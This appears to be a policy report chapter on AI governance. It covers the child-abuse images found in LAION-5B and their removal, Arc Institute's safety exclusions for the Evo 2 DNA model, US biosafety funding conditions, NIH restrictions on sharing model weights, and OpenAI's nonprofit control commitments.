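Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describes the process. LAION started from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Its software extracted the address of each image along with its "alt text", the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. It then downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to turn each image and each caption into a list of numbers. If a caption fits its image, the two lists point in similar directions, which LAION measured as

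similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a is the image's list and b is the caption's. A score of 1 means that the lists point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates. This test measured whether a caption fitted its image, not whether the image was legal. A separate filter, also based on CLIP, was supposed to catch illegal content.

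For the remaining pairs, LAION published the web address, the caption and several scores, including an estimate of how likely the image was to be unsafe. It never distributed the images, so anyone who wanted to train a model on them had to download them from the original websites.

LAION built the dataset cheaply by the standards of the field, using about 300 small rented machines that could each process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Hugging Face, Doodlebot and Stability AI provided computing. Stability AI also funded the dataset's development, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Developers used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI backed. Google has confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its Imagen model, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset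 is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

LAION called the dataset "uncurated", warned that it could contain disturbing material, and advised against using it for finished commercial products. But the licence allowed any use, so companies could ignore the advice without breaking any rule.

### The Stanford study

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating LAION-5B in September 2023, after someone outside the university had noticed what looked like illegal material in the dataset and couldn't get anyone to act. Thiel described the search in an interview with the journalist Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

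The law doesn't let researchers search for such images, so Thiel's team worked without opening them. It took the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each image, computes a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The team passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to look at them. The team then used the confirmed cases to find similar entries and checked those too. Software from Thorn, a child safety organisation, flagged possible abuse images that weren't yet on any list.

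*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, reported 3,226 entries of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. Outside bodies had confirmed 1,008 of them.

The confirmed entries were a tiny share of the dataset but probably an undercount. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined about 32 million entries, roughly half of one percent of the total, though it focused on those most likely to link to CSAM. About 30% of the links it checked were already dead. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found.

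The effect of these images on the models is harder to determine. The study doesn't claim that they drastically changed the output, because a model that has learned about children and about sexual activity can combine the two without having seen such images. But according to the study, the images probably had some influence, and repeated copies of an image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Thiel told Hendrix of at least five recent cases in which people appeared to have used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make explicit images of schoolchildren.

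Thiel blamed both LAION's filter and the developers who trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION had given them a safety score for every entry, but they trained on a broad sample that included the entries rated unsafe. A duty that applied only to the dataset's publisher would not have covered the developers' choice of training data.

### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the study came out. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) said it had spoken to Hamburg's data protection commissioner and that European privacy law required such data to be deleted immediately. A regulator with legal powers had therefore become involved, but only after the press had learned of the story.

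LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it worked with the Canadian centre, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel. The centre and the foundation supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images and their addresses. LAION compared these, and others from Thiel, with its own records and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. It also removed links matching a list of 399 from Human Rights Watch, which was concerned about children's private information.

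Thiel had warned that a cleaned version could do harm, because anyone who compared it with the original would get a list of the links LAION had removed. In response, LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that the comparison wouldn't single out the illegal ones.

LAION reasonably calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to material that its partners knew about, since many of those links were probably dead. But LAION also says its work supports a total of one to two thousand "and not larger", which doesn't follow, because the partners' lists can't include images that nobody has reported, and LAION's exact fingerprints no longer match if an image changes at all. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied matched LAION's records.

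Access to the new version is tighter, and users must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. Its licence still permits commercial use, though LAION strongly advises against it.

### What openness did and didn't do

Thiel told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because LAION had been open about its data. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies can check. Stanford scanned only LAION's dataset, as Fortune (2023) reported, so the finding is no evidence that a nonprofit was more careless than a company with secret data. It would be perverse if LAION's openness left it with a worse reputation than builders that don't let outsiders inspect their data.

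Other researchers have used the same openness to question LAION's technical choices. The research project Knowing Machines calculated that raising the similarity threshold by 0.01 would have removed more than 937 million pairs, about 16% of the dataset. A small and fairly arbitrary choice of threshold thus determined much of the data used to train later models.

But inspection came too late to prevent the harm. LAION could withdraw its list of links, but not the images others had already downloaded. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central body hosts the data. Thiel also estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The study recommended withdrawing such models where they lacked safety measures.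 Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face about eight months later.

The dataset's openness also did not make anyone responsible for checking it. LAION's leaders had discussed the risk in public chats as early as 2021. When a researcher asked about illegal material in LAION-5B, the reply was that LAION had tried to remove it but there was "no guarantee all of them are out", 404 Media reported. Other people had seen worrying captions, but nobody had measured the problem until Stanford took up the question. LAION had been candid about the risk, but it was not accountable for it in Bovens's sense because no forum could tell it to wait.

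LAION says it learned of the study from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair because security researchers usually warn a developer so that it can fix a fault before the public hears of it. An audit agreement could have required that warning and set a deadline for LAION to act.

### What an audit before release would have needed

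Tools for filtering out known abuse images already existed when LAION was assembling the dataset. Thiel says LAION could have removed every such image at that stage if it had consulted a child safety organisation. Filtering would have missed images not yet identified as abuse, but it would have removed most of what the later search found.

LAION almost did this by accident. In early 2023 it computed exact fingerprints for the images in LAION-5B, because other researchers had shown that an attacker could swap harmful pictures into a dataset of links. It compared those fingerprints with the abuse lists a year later. For most of 2023, LAION had the fingerprints it needed for the check and lacked only the lists.

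An audit's result would have depended heavily on the list used. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million fingerprints produced 18 matches, while the Canadian centre's 14 million produced 1,129. An auditor who used only the British foundation's list could have declared the dataset almost clean. A duty to "check for illegal content" would need to name the lists, or at least require more than one.

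Exact fingerprints miss altered copies, and PhotoDNA is better at finding them. However, Thiel recalled that the service accepts five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would take

5.85 billion ÷ 5 ≈ 1.17 billion seconds, or about 37 years.

An auditor would have needed a much higher limit from Microsoft, or a set of similar fingerprints to use on its own machines. Thiel said child protection bodies would first need the computing power to produce such a set from the images they hold.

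LAION could match image fingerprints under agreements with the two child protection bodies, because matching doesn't require anyone to open an image. Confirming a match does require someone to look at the image, which an ordinary AI auditor isn't legally allowed to do. Any audit would therefore have needed a partner like the Canadian centre, with enough staff to handle the referrals.

Fingerprinting the images during the download would have added little computing expense, since LAION's software could download all 5.85 billion in a week on ten machines. The larger expense would have been the time of people who knew what to ask for. Thiel told Fortune that the builders seemed to be enthusiasts without "a ton of experience" with safety measures. A sponsor that could pay for 300 machines could probably have paid for a few weeks of expert advice, or made its support conditional on LAION getting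 some.

Even a good check of this kind would have missed most of the intimate pictures in the dataset that were published without the consent of the people in them, because most of them are not on any list. Thiel came to think LAION should leave out whole categories, such as explicit images or images of children. This would be a more drastic version of the filtering that the Apertus team applied to its text.

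### The Hamburg copyright case

While LAION was cleaning its dataset, it was also defending a lawsuit over how it had built the dataset. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, asked the courts to stop LAION from copying one of his photographs. In the second half of 2021, LAION had downloaded a preview of the photograph from a picture agency's website, which banned automated programs, to compare the image with its caption.

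German law, following an EU directive, has two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information. Section 44b of the Copyright Act lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable form. Section 60d lets research organisations copy them even if the owner has objected, provided the organisations pursue non-commercial purposes or meet one of the law's alternative conditions.

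The regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception. According to Pesch's *The case of LAION* (2025), it held that making a dataset to give away is non-commercial, whatever others later do with it. The higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and found that both exceptions applied. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the agency's ban was in ordinary prose, which did not count as machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture. The court held that building the dataset was research because it was methodical, aimed at later knowledge and open to verification. Commercial use by others didn't change that, since no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

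The Federal Court of Justice heard a further appeal in September 2026. The photographer's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example, as AFP reported in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It may refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, and Preiss (2026) considered a referral likely in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*.

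In a November opinion in a case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to that court, wrote that the general exception usually covers AI training, provided that developers don't take works from obviously illegal sources (Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*). If the judges agree, companies will be able to do much of what LAION did. Research organisations' main remaining advantage would be that they can ignore opt-outs.

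The conditions for that advantage concern an organisation's purpose and who controls it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces in English the passages of sections 44b and 60d that the Federal Court quoted in announcing the hearing. Those passages don't require anyone to check a dataset for dangerous or illegal material before publishing it. The appeal court counted the fact that others could verify LAION's work in its favour, but the law didn't require anyone to do so.

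It is reasonable that copyright law's research exception does not require checks for abuse images, because copyright law settles disputes between owners and users, and criminal and privacy law already deal with such images. But criminal and privacy law led to action on LAION-5B only after outsiders had found the images, whereas the research exception applied from the first download. A legislature that wanted checks before release could make them a condition of the exception, much as some proposed safe harbours would protect only developers who follow good practice. A small association would then have to find a child protection partner before publishing. LAION found one willing to share its list within about three months of the takedown.

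## Evo 2 and the safety conditions on publicly funded biology

LAION published its dataset before anyone had properly checked it for illegal images. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, took more care with Evo 2, a biological model released in February 2025. It left the most worrying data out of the training set, tested the model and then published everything. No AI law required these precautions. American funders have attached safety conditions to biology grants for 50 years, but almost none of those conditions apply to a model like Evo 2.

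### A model trained on DNA

Pannu (2025) explained in testimony to Congress that biological AI models learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, instead of text and pictures. A biological foundation model is a broad model that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Evo 2 works much like a language model whose alphabet is A, C, G and T, the chemical units (nucleotides) that make up DNA. By training to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA, it learns patterns such as where genes begin and which changes rarely survive in nature.

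Researchers can use those patterns to judge a mutation by comparing two probabilities:

score = log P(altered sequence) − log P(original sequence)

If the model assigns the altered version of a gene one-thousandth the probability of the original, the score is about −6.9. A score that low suggests that evolution has removed similar changes, so the mutation may well cause disease. The model can score mutations this way without being trained on a list of harmful ones. It can also write new DNA one letter at a time.

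The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 100,000 genomes, according to *From rules to foundation models*, a review of machine learning in drug design. Training took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA chips, Drug Discovery News reported in *AI model trained on 100,000 species*. NVIDIA collaborated on the project and supplied the computing through its cloud service.

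Few biological models need anything like this. According to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, universities build the vast majority of publicly described models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and a shortage of good data seems to limit the field more than a shortage of computing power. Much of the data is free, and the most widely used source is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Labs can also adapt someone else's model, and 58 models in the survey build on the ESM-2 family of protein models.

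Companies are far more prominent among the 72 models Epoch AI classes as notable. Drug companies may also have undisclosed models, so the universities' lead could be smaller than it looks.

### What Arc left out

Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* describes Evo 2 as fully open, so Arc had to decide what would go into the model before releasing it.

Before training, the developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi). A comparison table from NVIDIA shows that they kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria.

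The developers then checked whether the removal had worked. ScienceBlog reported that the model performed poorly on sequences from the missing viruses, and no better than chance on some tasks. The developers also tried to make it produce proteins from disease-causing viruses and described the results as "effectively random". These were good tests because they measured what the finished model could do, not just which files the team had deleted. As with Apertus, outsiders can repeat the tests.

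Researchers have since questioned how durable such an exclusion is once a model's weights are public, because further training can undo some safeguards, as Epoch AI cautions.

The exclusion also means that Evo 2 will be of little help to a vaccine researcher who works on influenza. Arc had to weigh that loss against the danger of misuse, and it did so without a regulator or a public hearing.

If Arc had decided to keep the viruses in, the AI laws would not have stopped it. The usual estimate of Evo 2's training computation is

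6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

That is about 2% of the American states' threshold and 22% of the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. A model that handles only genetic sequences may not count as general-purpose in any case. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2.

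### How many biological models have safeguards

Arc's precautions are unusual. Epoch AI searched academic databases for papers on biological models, used language models to sort the roughly 34,000 candidates, and identified 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, such as filtered training data, blocked outputs or limits on who could use the model. More than half of the models with safeguards were big companies' general language models, almost all of which have them. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented pre-release risk assessment.

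The count is a poor measure of how many developers have been careless, because many of these models probably don't need a safeguard and the survey didn't separate them from the ones that do. The survey also recorded only whether a safeguard existed, not whether it worked. Staff checked by hand every entry that listed a safeguard but relied on software for most of the entries that listed none, so the survey is more likely to have missed safeguards than to have counted ones that don't exist.

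In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov had earlier found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The two lists cover different kinds of model, so the slightly higher figure isn't evidence of progress.

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify which AI-enabled biological tools deserve concern. Zakaria (2026) describes their method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, mostly from published papers and experts' suggestions. It narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, then to 57 for close study. It rated each of these on how much its abilities could help someone do harm and on how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into one score.

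RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* put 13 tools in its "red" group, the highest level of concern, and 15 in an "amber" group that needs case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools were open source. The scoring may partly explain this high share, since a tool anyone can download presumably rates higher for availability.

The team chose the 57 tools for variety and advanced abilities, so its results don't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The index also describes a fast-changing field at one point in time. Most of the 57 were less than 18 months old when the team studied them, and RAND is now building a version of the index that it will update continuously.

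Still, the index is more useful to a funder than a count of safeguards. A funder that required a full safety audit of every biological model would waste most of its money. A quick screening like this one would clear about half of even the most advanced tools, and experts could then study the rest.

### Fifty years of conditions on laboratory work

Biologists already work under this kind of screening when they do physical experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the guidelines became the framework for much of today's biosafety system.

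The guidelines are a condition of NIH awards. An institution that accepts an award and does this kind of research must register a biosafety committee with NIH and report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, according to an NIH summary (2026). It must report some exposures immediately. Anyone can ask for the incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act, whereas California, New York and Illinois exempt AI companies' incident reports from public-records requests.

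Private companies without NIH money can follow the guidelines voluntarily. Federal biosafety policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The main exception is a law on listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, which applies regardless of funding. So two laboratories can do the same experiment, and only the one with public money has to have a committee and report its accidents.

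In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins. Each institution would have to submit a written assurance that it will comply, and NIH would have to approve a new one every four years. The policy would still bind only institutions that NIH supports and still concern laboratory work. NIH's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for researchers, explains that the existing biosafety rules apply to AI work only if it involves physical experiments that the rules cover, so they don't apply to training a model on a computer.

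### Dual-use research policy

Dual-use research is work with a legitimate purpose that could also be used to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) was due to take effect in May 2025. It addressed AI only weakly, by encouraging institutions to oversee computational work that could produce models directly enabling the design of certain dangerous pathogens, regardless of who funded it.

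In the month the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, and ordered a replacement policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026.

Researchers who apply for federal money must now declare in writing whether their project could make a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. Agencies may not fund work that meets the definition of such research. Work that might meet it goes to a review panel at the researcher's institution and then to a single independent national body, which should decide within 90 days where practicable. If researchers find partway through that their work may have met that definition, they must stop and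 tell the agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no such risk. AI funders could do the same. Ai2 and the Apertus team choose and report their own safety tests, and random outside checks would give them a reason to be careful even when nobody has complained.

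#### Where the policy stops

The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. For example, the policy doesn't prohibit a university from training a model that can design a dangerous organism and publishing the weights, but it does apply if the university then asks for a grant to make the organism.

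The White House will set up a group of officials to monitor AI in biology. The administration chose this over banning funds for hazardous biological projects that use AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The new policy gives universities less responsibility for AI than the 2024 policy, which encouraged them to examine their own models.

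There is a decent argument for applying safety conditions only to laboratory work, not to computer models. Someone has to make and test a design before it can hurt anybody, and many designs won't work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out. Making long pieces of DNA and getting them into living cells is also slow and expensive, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*. A rule that covered every computer model would burden thousands of harmless projects.

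The argument's weakness is that an open model's builder and its user are usually different people. A federally funded university can publish a model, and a private laboratory with no federal money can make what the model designs. The policy only "strongly encourages" such laboratories to follow equivalent procedures. The government admits in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop this research everywhere.

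The federal government has tried to narrow the gap by controlling the supply of DNA. A White House policy released on 5 November 2026 requires everyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check their customers and orders. This would catch some dangerous designs whichever model produced them, including models that are already public. But the policy also depends on federal funding, and it places the duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on model developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's own standards institute is concerned that current screening software may not recognise some AI-designed sequences.

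#### The price of stopping first

The July 2026 policy gave agencies until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review panels. Projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous under the 2025 order stayed paused in the meantime, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Some researchers had therefore been waiting more than a year for a review body that had not yet been created.

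In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The delay was avoidable whether or not they are right about the ban. A funder that wants safety reviews of AI models should set up the reviewers first, especially since a model that is a year late may be obsolete.

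### Facebook and the limits of ethics review

The rules for research on people have a similar gap. According to NIH, federal rules require review boards and informed consent for human research that it supports. The Food and Drug Administration applies separate rules to drug trials, regardless of who funds them. But a company that experiments on its own users without federal money can often avoid both sets of rules.

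For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from the news feeds of one group of users and some negative posts from those of another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which involved 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Facebook treated users' acceptance of its general data policy as consent.

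The review board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself and Hancock had access only to the results. After a public outcry, the journal that published the study expressed concern about the lack of consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules.

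The effects were tiny, and a review board might have approved the study. But a board would have had to consider whether some users were depressed or very young, and whether Facebook should tell people afterwards. Those questions, and the risk to users, would have been the same if a federal grant had paid for the work instead of advertising.

Biological models could end up in the same position. If NIH required safety tests for every model built with its grants, a university would have to test a virus-design tool while a drug company could publish a similar one untested. The requirement could also encourage universities to let a company do the risky part. Cornell's researcher did this, though probably not to avoid review.

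### A condition that forbids openness

NIH already restricts the release of some AI models through its data rather than its grants. It holds human genetic data that researchers may use only with permission, because the data could reveal private facts about the people who donated it. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classifies a generative model trained on this data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Approved researchers may build such a model if NIH agrees to the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must give it up when the project ends.

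The reason is that a generative model may memorise parts of its training data and later leak them, as NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) explains. The Apertus team addressed the same problem by changing how its model learned. NIH has asked for advice on such technical methods, which might eventually let researchers share models without exposing donors.

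This is much stricter than the general terms of the National Science Foundation, which don't establish whether a model's weights are data or software. It shows that a public body can control the release of weights if it defines them clearly and acts before anyone publishes them. Because the duty is a condition of access to the data, it applies to anyone who gets access, including a company that pays for its own research.

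The condition protects people in the dataset, but not people a model might harm. It requires a model trained on restricted human genomes to stay private even if the model is useless to a criminal, but puts no such limit on a model trained on public pathogen genomes.

It also makes outside scrutiny harder. Another team can't check a published result against the original model unless it has NIH's approval too, and once the project has closed there is no model left to check. NIH called the restriction a temporary pause in May 2025, and that December it proposed a broader policy on research participants' data (NIH, 2025). Under the March 2025 notice, researchers whose projects are about to expire can apply to renew them. Renewal lets them keep using their models but not publish them.

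## OpenAI and nonprofit control

Safety conditions on American biology research depend on a public funder that can withhold money or data. A charity that raises its own money may have no such funder, so anyone who trusts it relies mostly on its legal form. OpenAI began as a charity and is now a company that a charity controls. Its history is the best evidence so far of what a charity's legal form guarantees in an AI developer.

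### Why people trust nonprofits

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the leading explanation for nonprofits, which he called contract failure, in 1980. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, restates it. Patients, nursing home residents and students often can't judge the quality of what they are paying for. A for-profit provider can lower that quality and pass the savings to its owners. A nonprofit may pay salaries but may not distribute profits, so its managers have less to gain from cheating and buyers have more reason to trust it. Donors have the same problem. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of someone who donates to famine relief abroad and can't easily check how the organisation uses the money.

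AI seems to fit Hansmann's theory well. A user can tell whether a chatbot writes good code, but not whether its developer skipped testing whether it would help someone make nerve agents. The theory therefore predicts that people who care about safety will prefer nonprofit developers, while people who care only about code will choose whichever chatbot writes it best.

Other scholars doubt that the nonprofit form deserves this trust. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, accepted a version of the theory for donors but thought it confused matters when applied to customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that bad work saves effort as well as money, so nonprofit managers have a reason to cheat too. The head of an AI charity who skips a safety test can't pocket the money saved, but does avoid weeks of tedious work. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*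 is more hopeful, arguing that a shared purpose can keep managers and staff in line without shareholders to watch them. That is probably true of some organisations, but an outsider would struggle to tell which.

The theory also concerns people who pay, as donors or as customers, and a dangerous model can hurt someone who has done neither.

The ban on distributing profits gives customers less assurance when a charity controls a company, because the ban applies to the charity, while the company can have investors who expect a return. Charitable foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the watchmaker Rolex, but customers can judge a beer by tasting it. Customers can't judge an AI company's safety so directly, so they have to hope that the charity's directors will overrule the company when safety requires it.

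### From charity to company

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk, one of the founders, contributed $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the charity to raise money from investors. It capped their returns, at 100 times the original investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. A first investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. This rule was much looser than Hansmann's, because investors still wanted every dollar of profit up to the cap.

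The charity's board controlled the company, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make the staff stay, and control of the company would have been of little use without them.

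OpenAI next proposed to end the charity's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". After both attorneys general pressed the company, it agreed to leave the charity in control.

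In October 2025, the company became a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders and a stated public purpose, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* (2025).

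This negotiation is the clearest success of charity law in OpenAI's history. An ordinary company wouldn't have needed to convince two attorneys general that its restructuring protected a charitable mission.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms, and Delaware secured very similar ones. The memorandum is binding until both sides agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

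The foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets.

OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. If testers wanted three more months with a model that was ready for sale, directors of an ordinary company could weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI's would have to ignore the revenue. None of the state AI laws goes this far. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because a director who wants the revenue can argue that the mission depends on it.

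The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can demand changes or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Nobody had that power over LAION when it published its dataset. But the committee is part of OpenAI's foundation, so it is an internal check rather than an outside audit.

The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to:

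- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a loss of the foundation's power to appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of the state

California may hire experts to review these changes at the foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter, and foundation directors must be available twice a year. But neither the memorandum nor Delaware's published list of commitments requires OpenAI to warn the state before releasing a dangerous model, or to report that one has escaped. Officials could ask about these matters at the meetings. The formal notices protect the charity's control of the company, and California has no matching right to hire experts to test a model.

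### How far the foundation uses its control

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the states announced the deal, a critic named Weissman called the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence came in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more data. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

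Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September. It confirmed that OpenAI was keeping five and presumed it was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as potential breaches, and the rest were uncertain, partly kept or not yet due. The campaign had good reason to look for violations, but it found no certain one. For most of the commitments, however, lawyers who follow the company closely couldn't tell whether it was complying.

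They couldn't see the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, for example, or find out how OpenAI defines "safety and security". They found no sign that the foundation had any staff to help oversee the company, even though the committee's members are all part-time directors. The foundation's committee can halt the company's releases, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety".

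The directors' independence is another weak point. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, so they have to supervise themselves. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who isn't on the company's board. The same page lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and says that Altman, OpenAI's president and another director held personal stakes in Cerebras. Charity officials have experience investigating this kind of conflict.

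### Charity filings and company accounts

Most sizable US charities must file a public annual return, Form 990, with the IRS. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must publish more about their finances, and sooner. The table compares these requirements with OpenAI's promises to the states.

| | Charity's Form 990 | Listed company | OpenAI's promises to the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | Income, spending, grants and assets, yearly | Audited accounts yearly, updates quarterly | No set financial disclosure to the public |
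| Leaders' pay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside examiner | The form itself requires none, but California requires audited accounts from larger charities | Independent financial auditor | State may hire experts to review certain transactions |
| Results of model tests | No | Only if they matter to investors | No |
| Decisions to delay a model | No | Only if they matter to investors | No specific duty to publish them |

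The foundation's Form 990 lists its officers' pay and the groups that received its grants. The form has no question about whether anyone tested a model, and it leaves out the company's full accounts because the company is a separate legal entity. Its purpose is to show where the money went, as is that of a financial audit of a grant-funded nonprofit such as Ai2.

Charity law gives outsiders a fairly good way to judge the OpenAI foundation's spending, because it supplies both the figures and a benchmark. In March 2026 the foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, or about 0.5% of a stake then worth nearly $200 billion. A private foundation, a type of charity with stricter rules, generally has to pay out about 5% a year, which would be about $10 billion. OpenAI's foundation isn't bound by that rule and might not be able to sell enough shares quickly to pay out that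 much. No similar benchmark exists for how often a safety committee should meet or how many staff it needs.

At least once a year, OpenAI must also publish a report that demonstrates progress toward its mission. The memorandum doesn't list what the report must cover, so OpenAI could fill it with grants and medical discoveries. OpenAI had not published the first report by September 2026.

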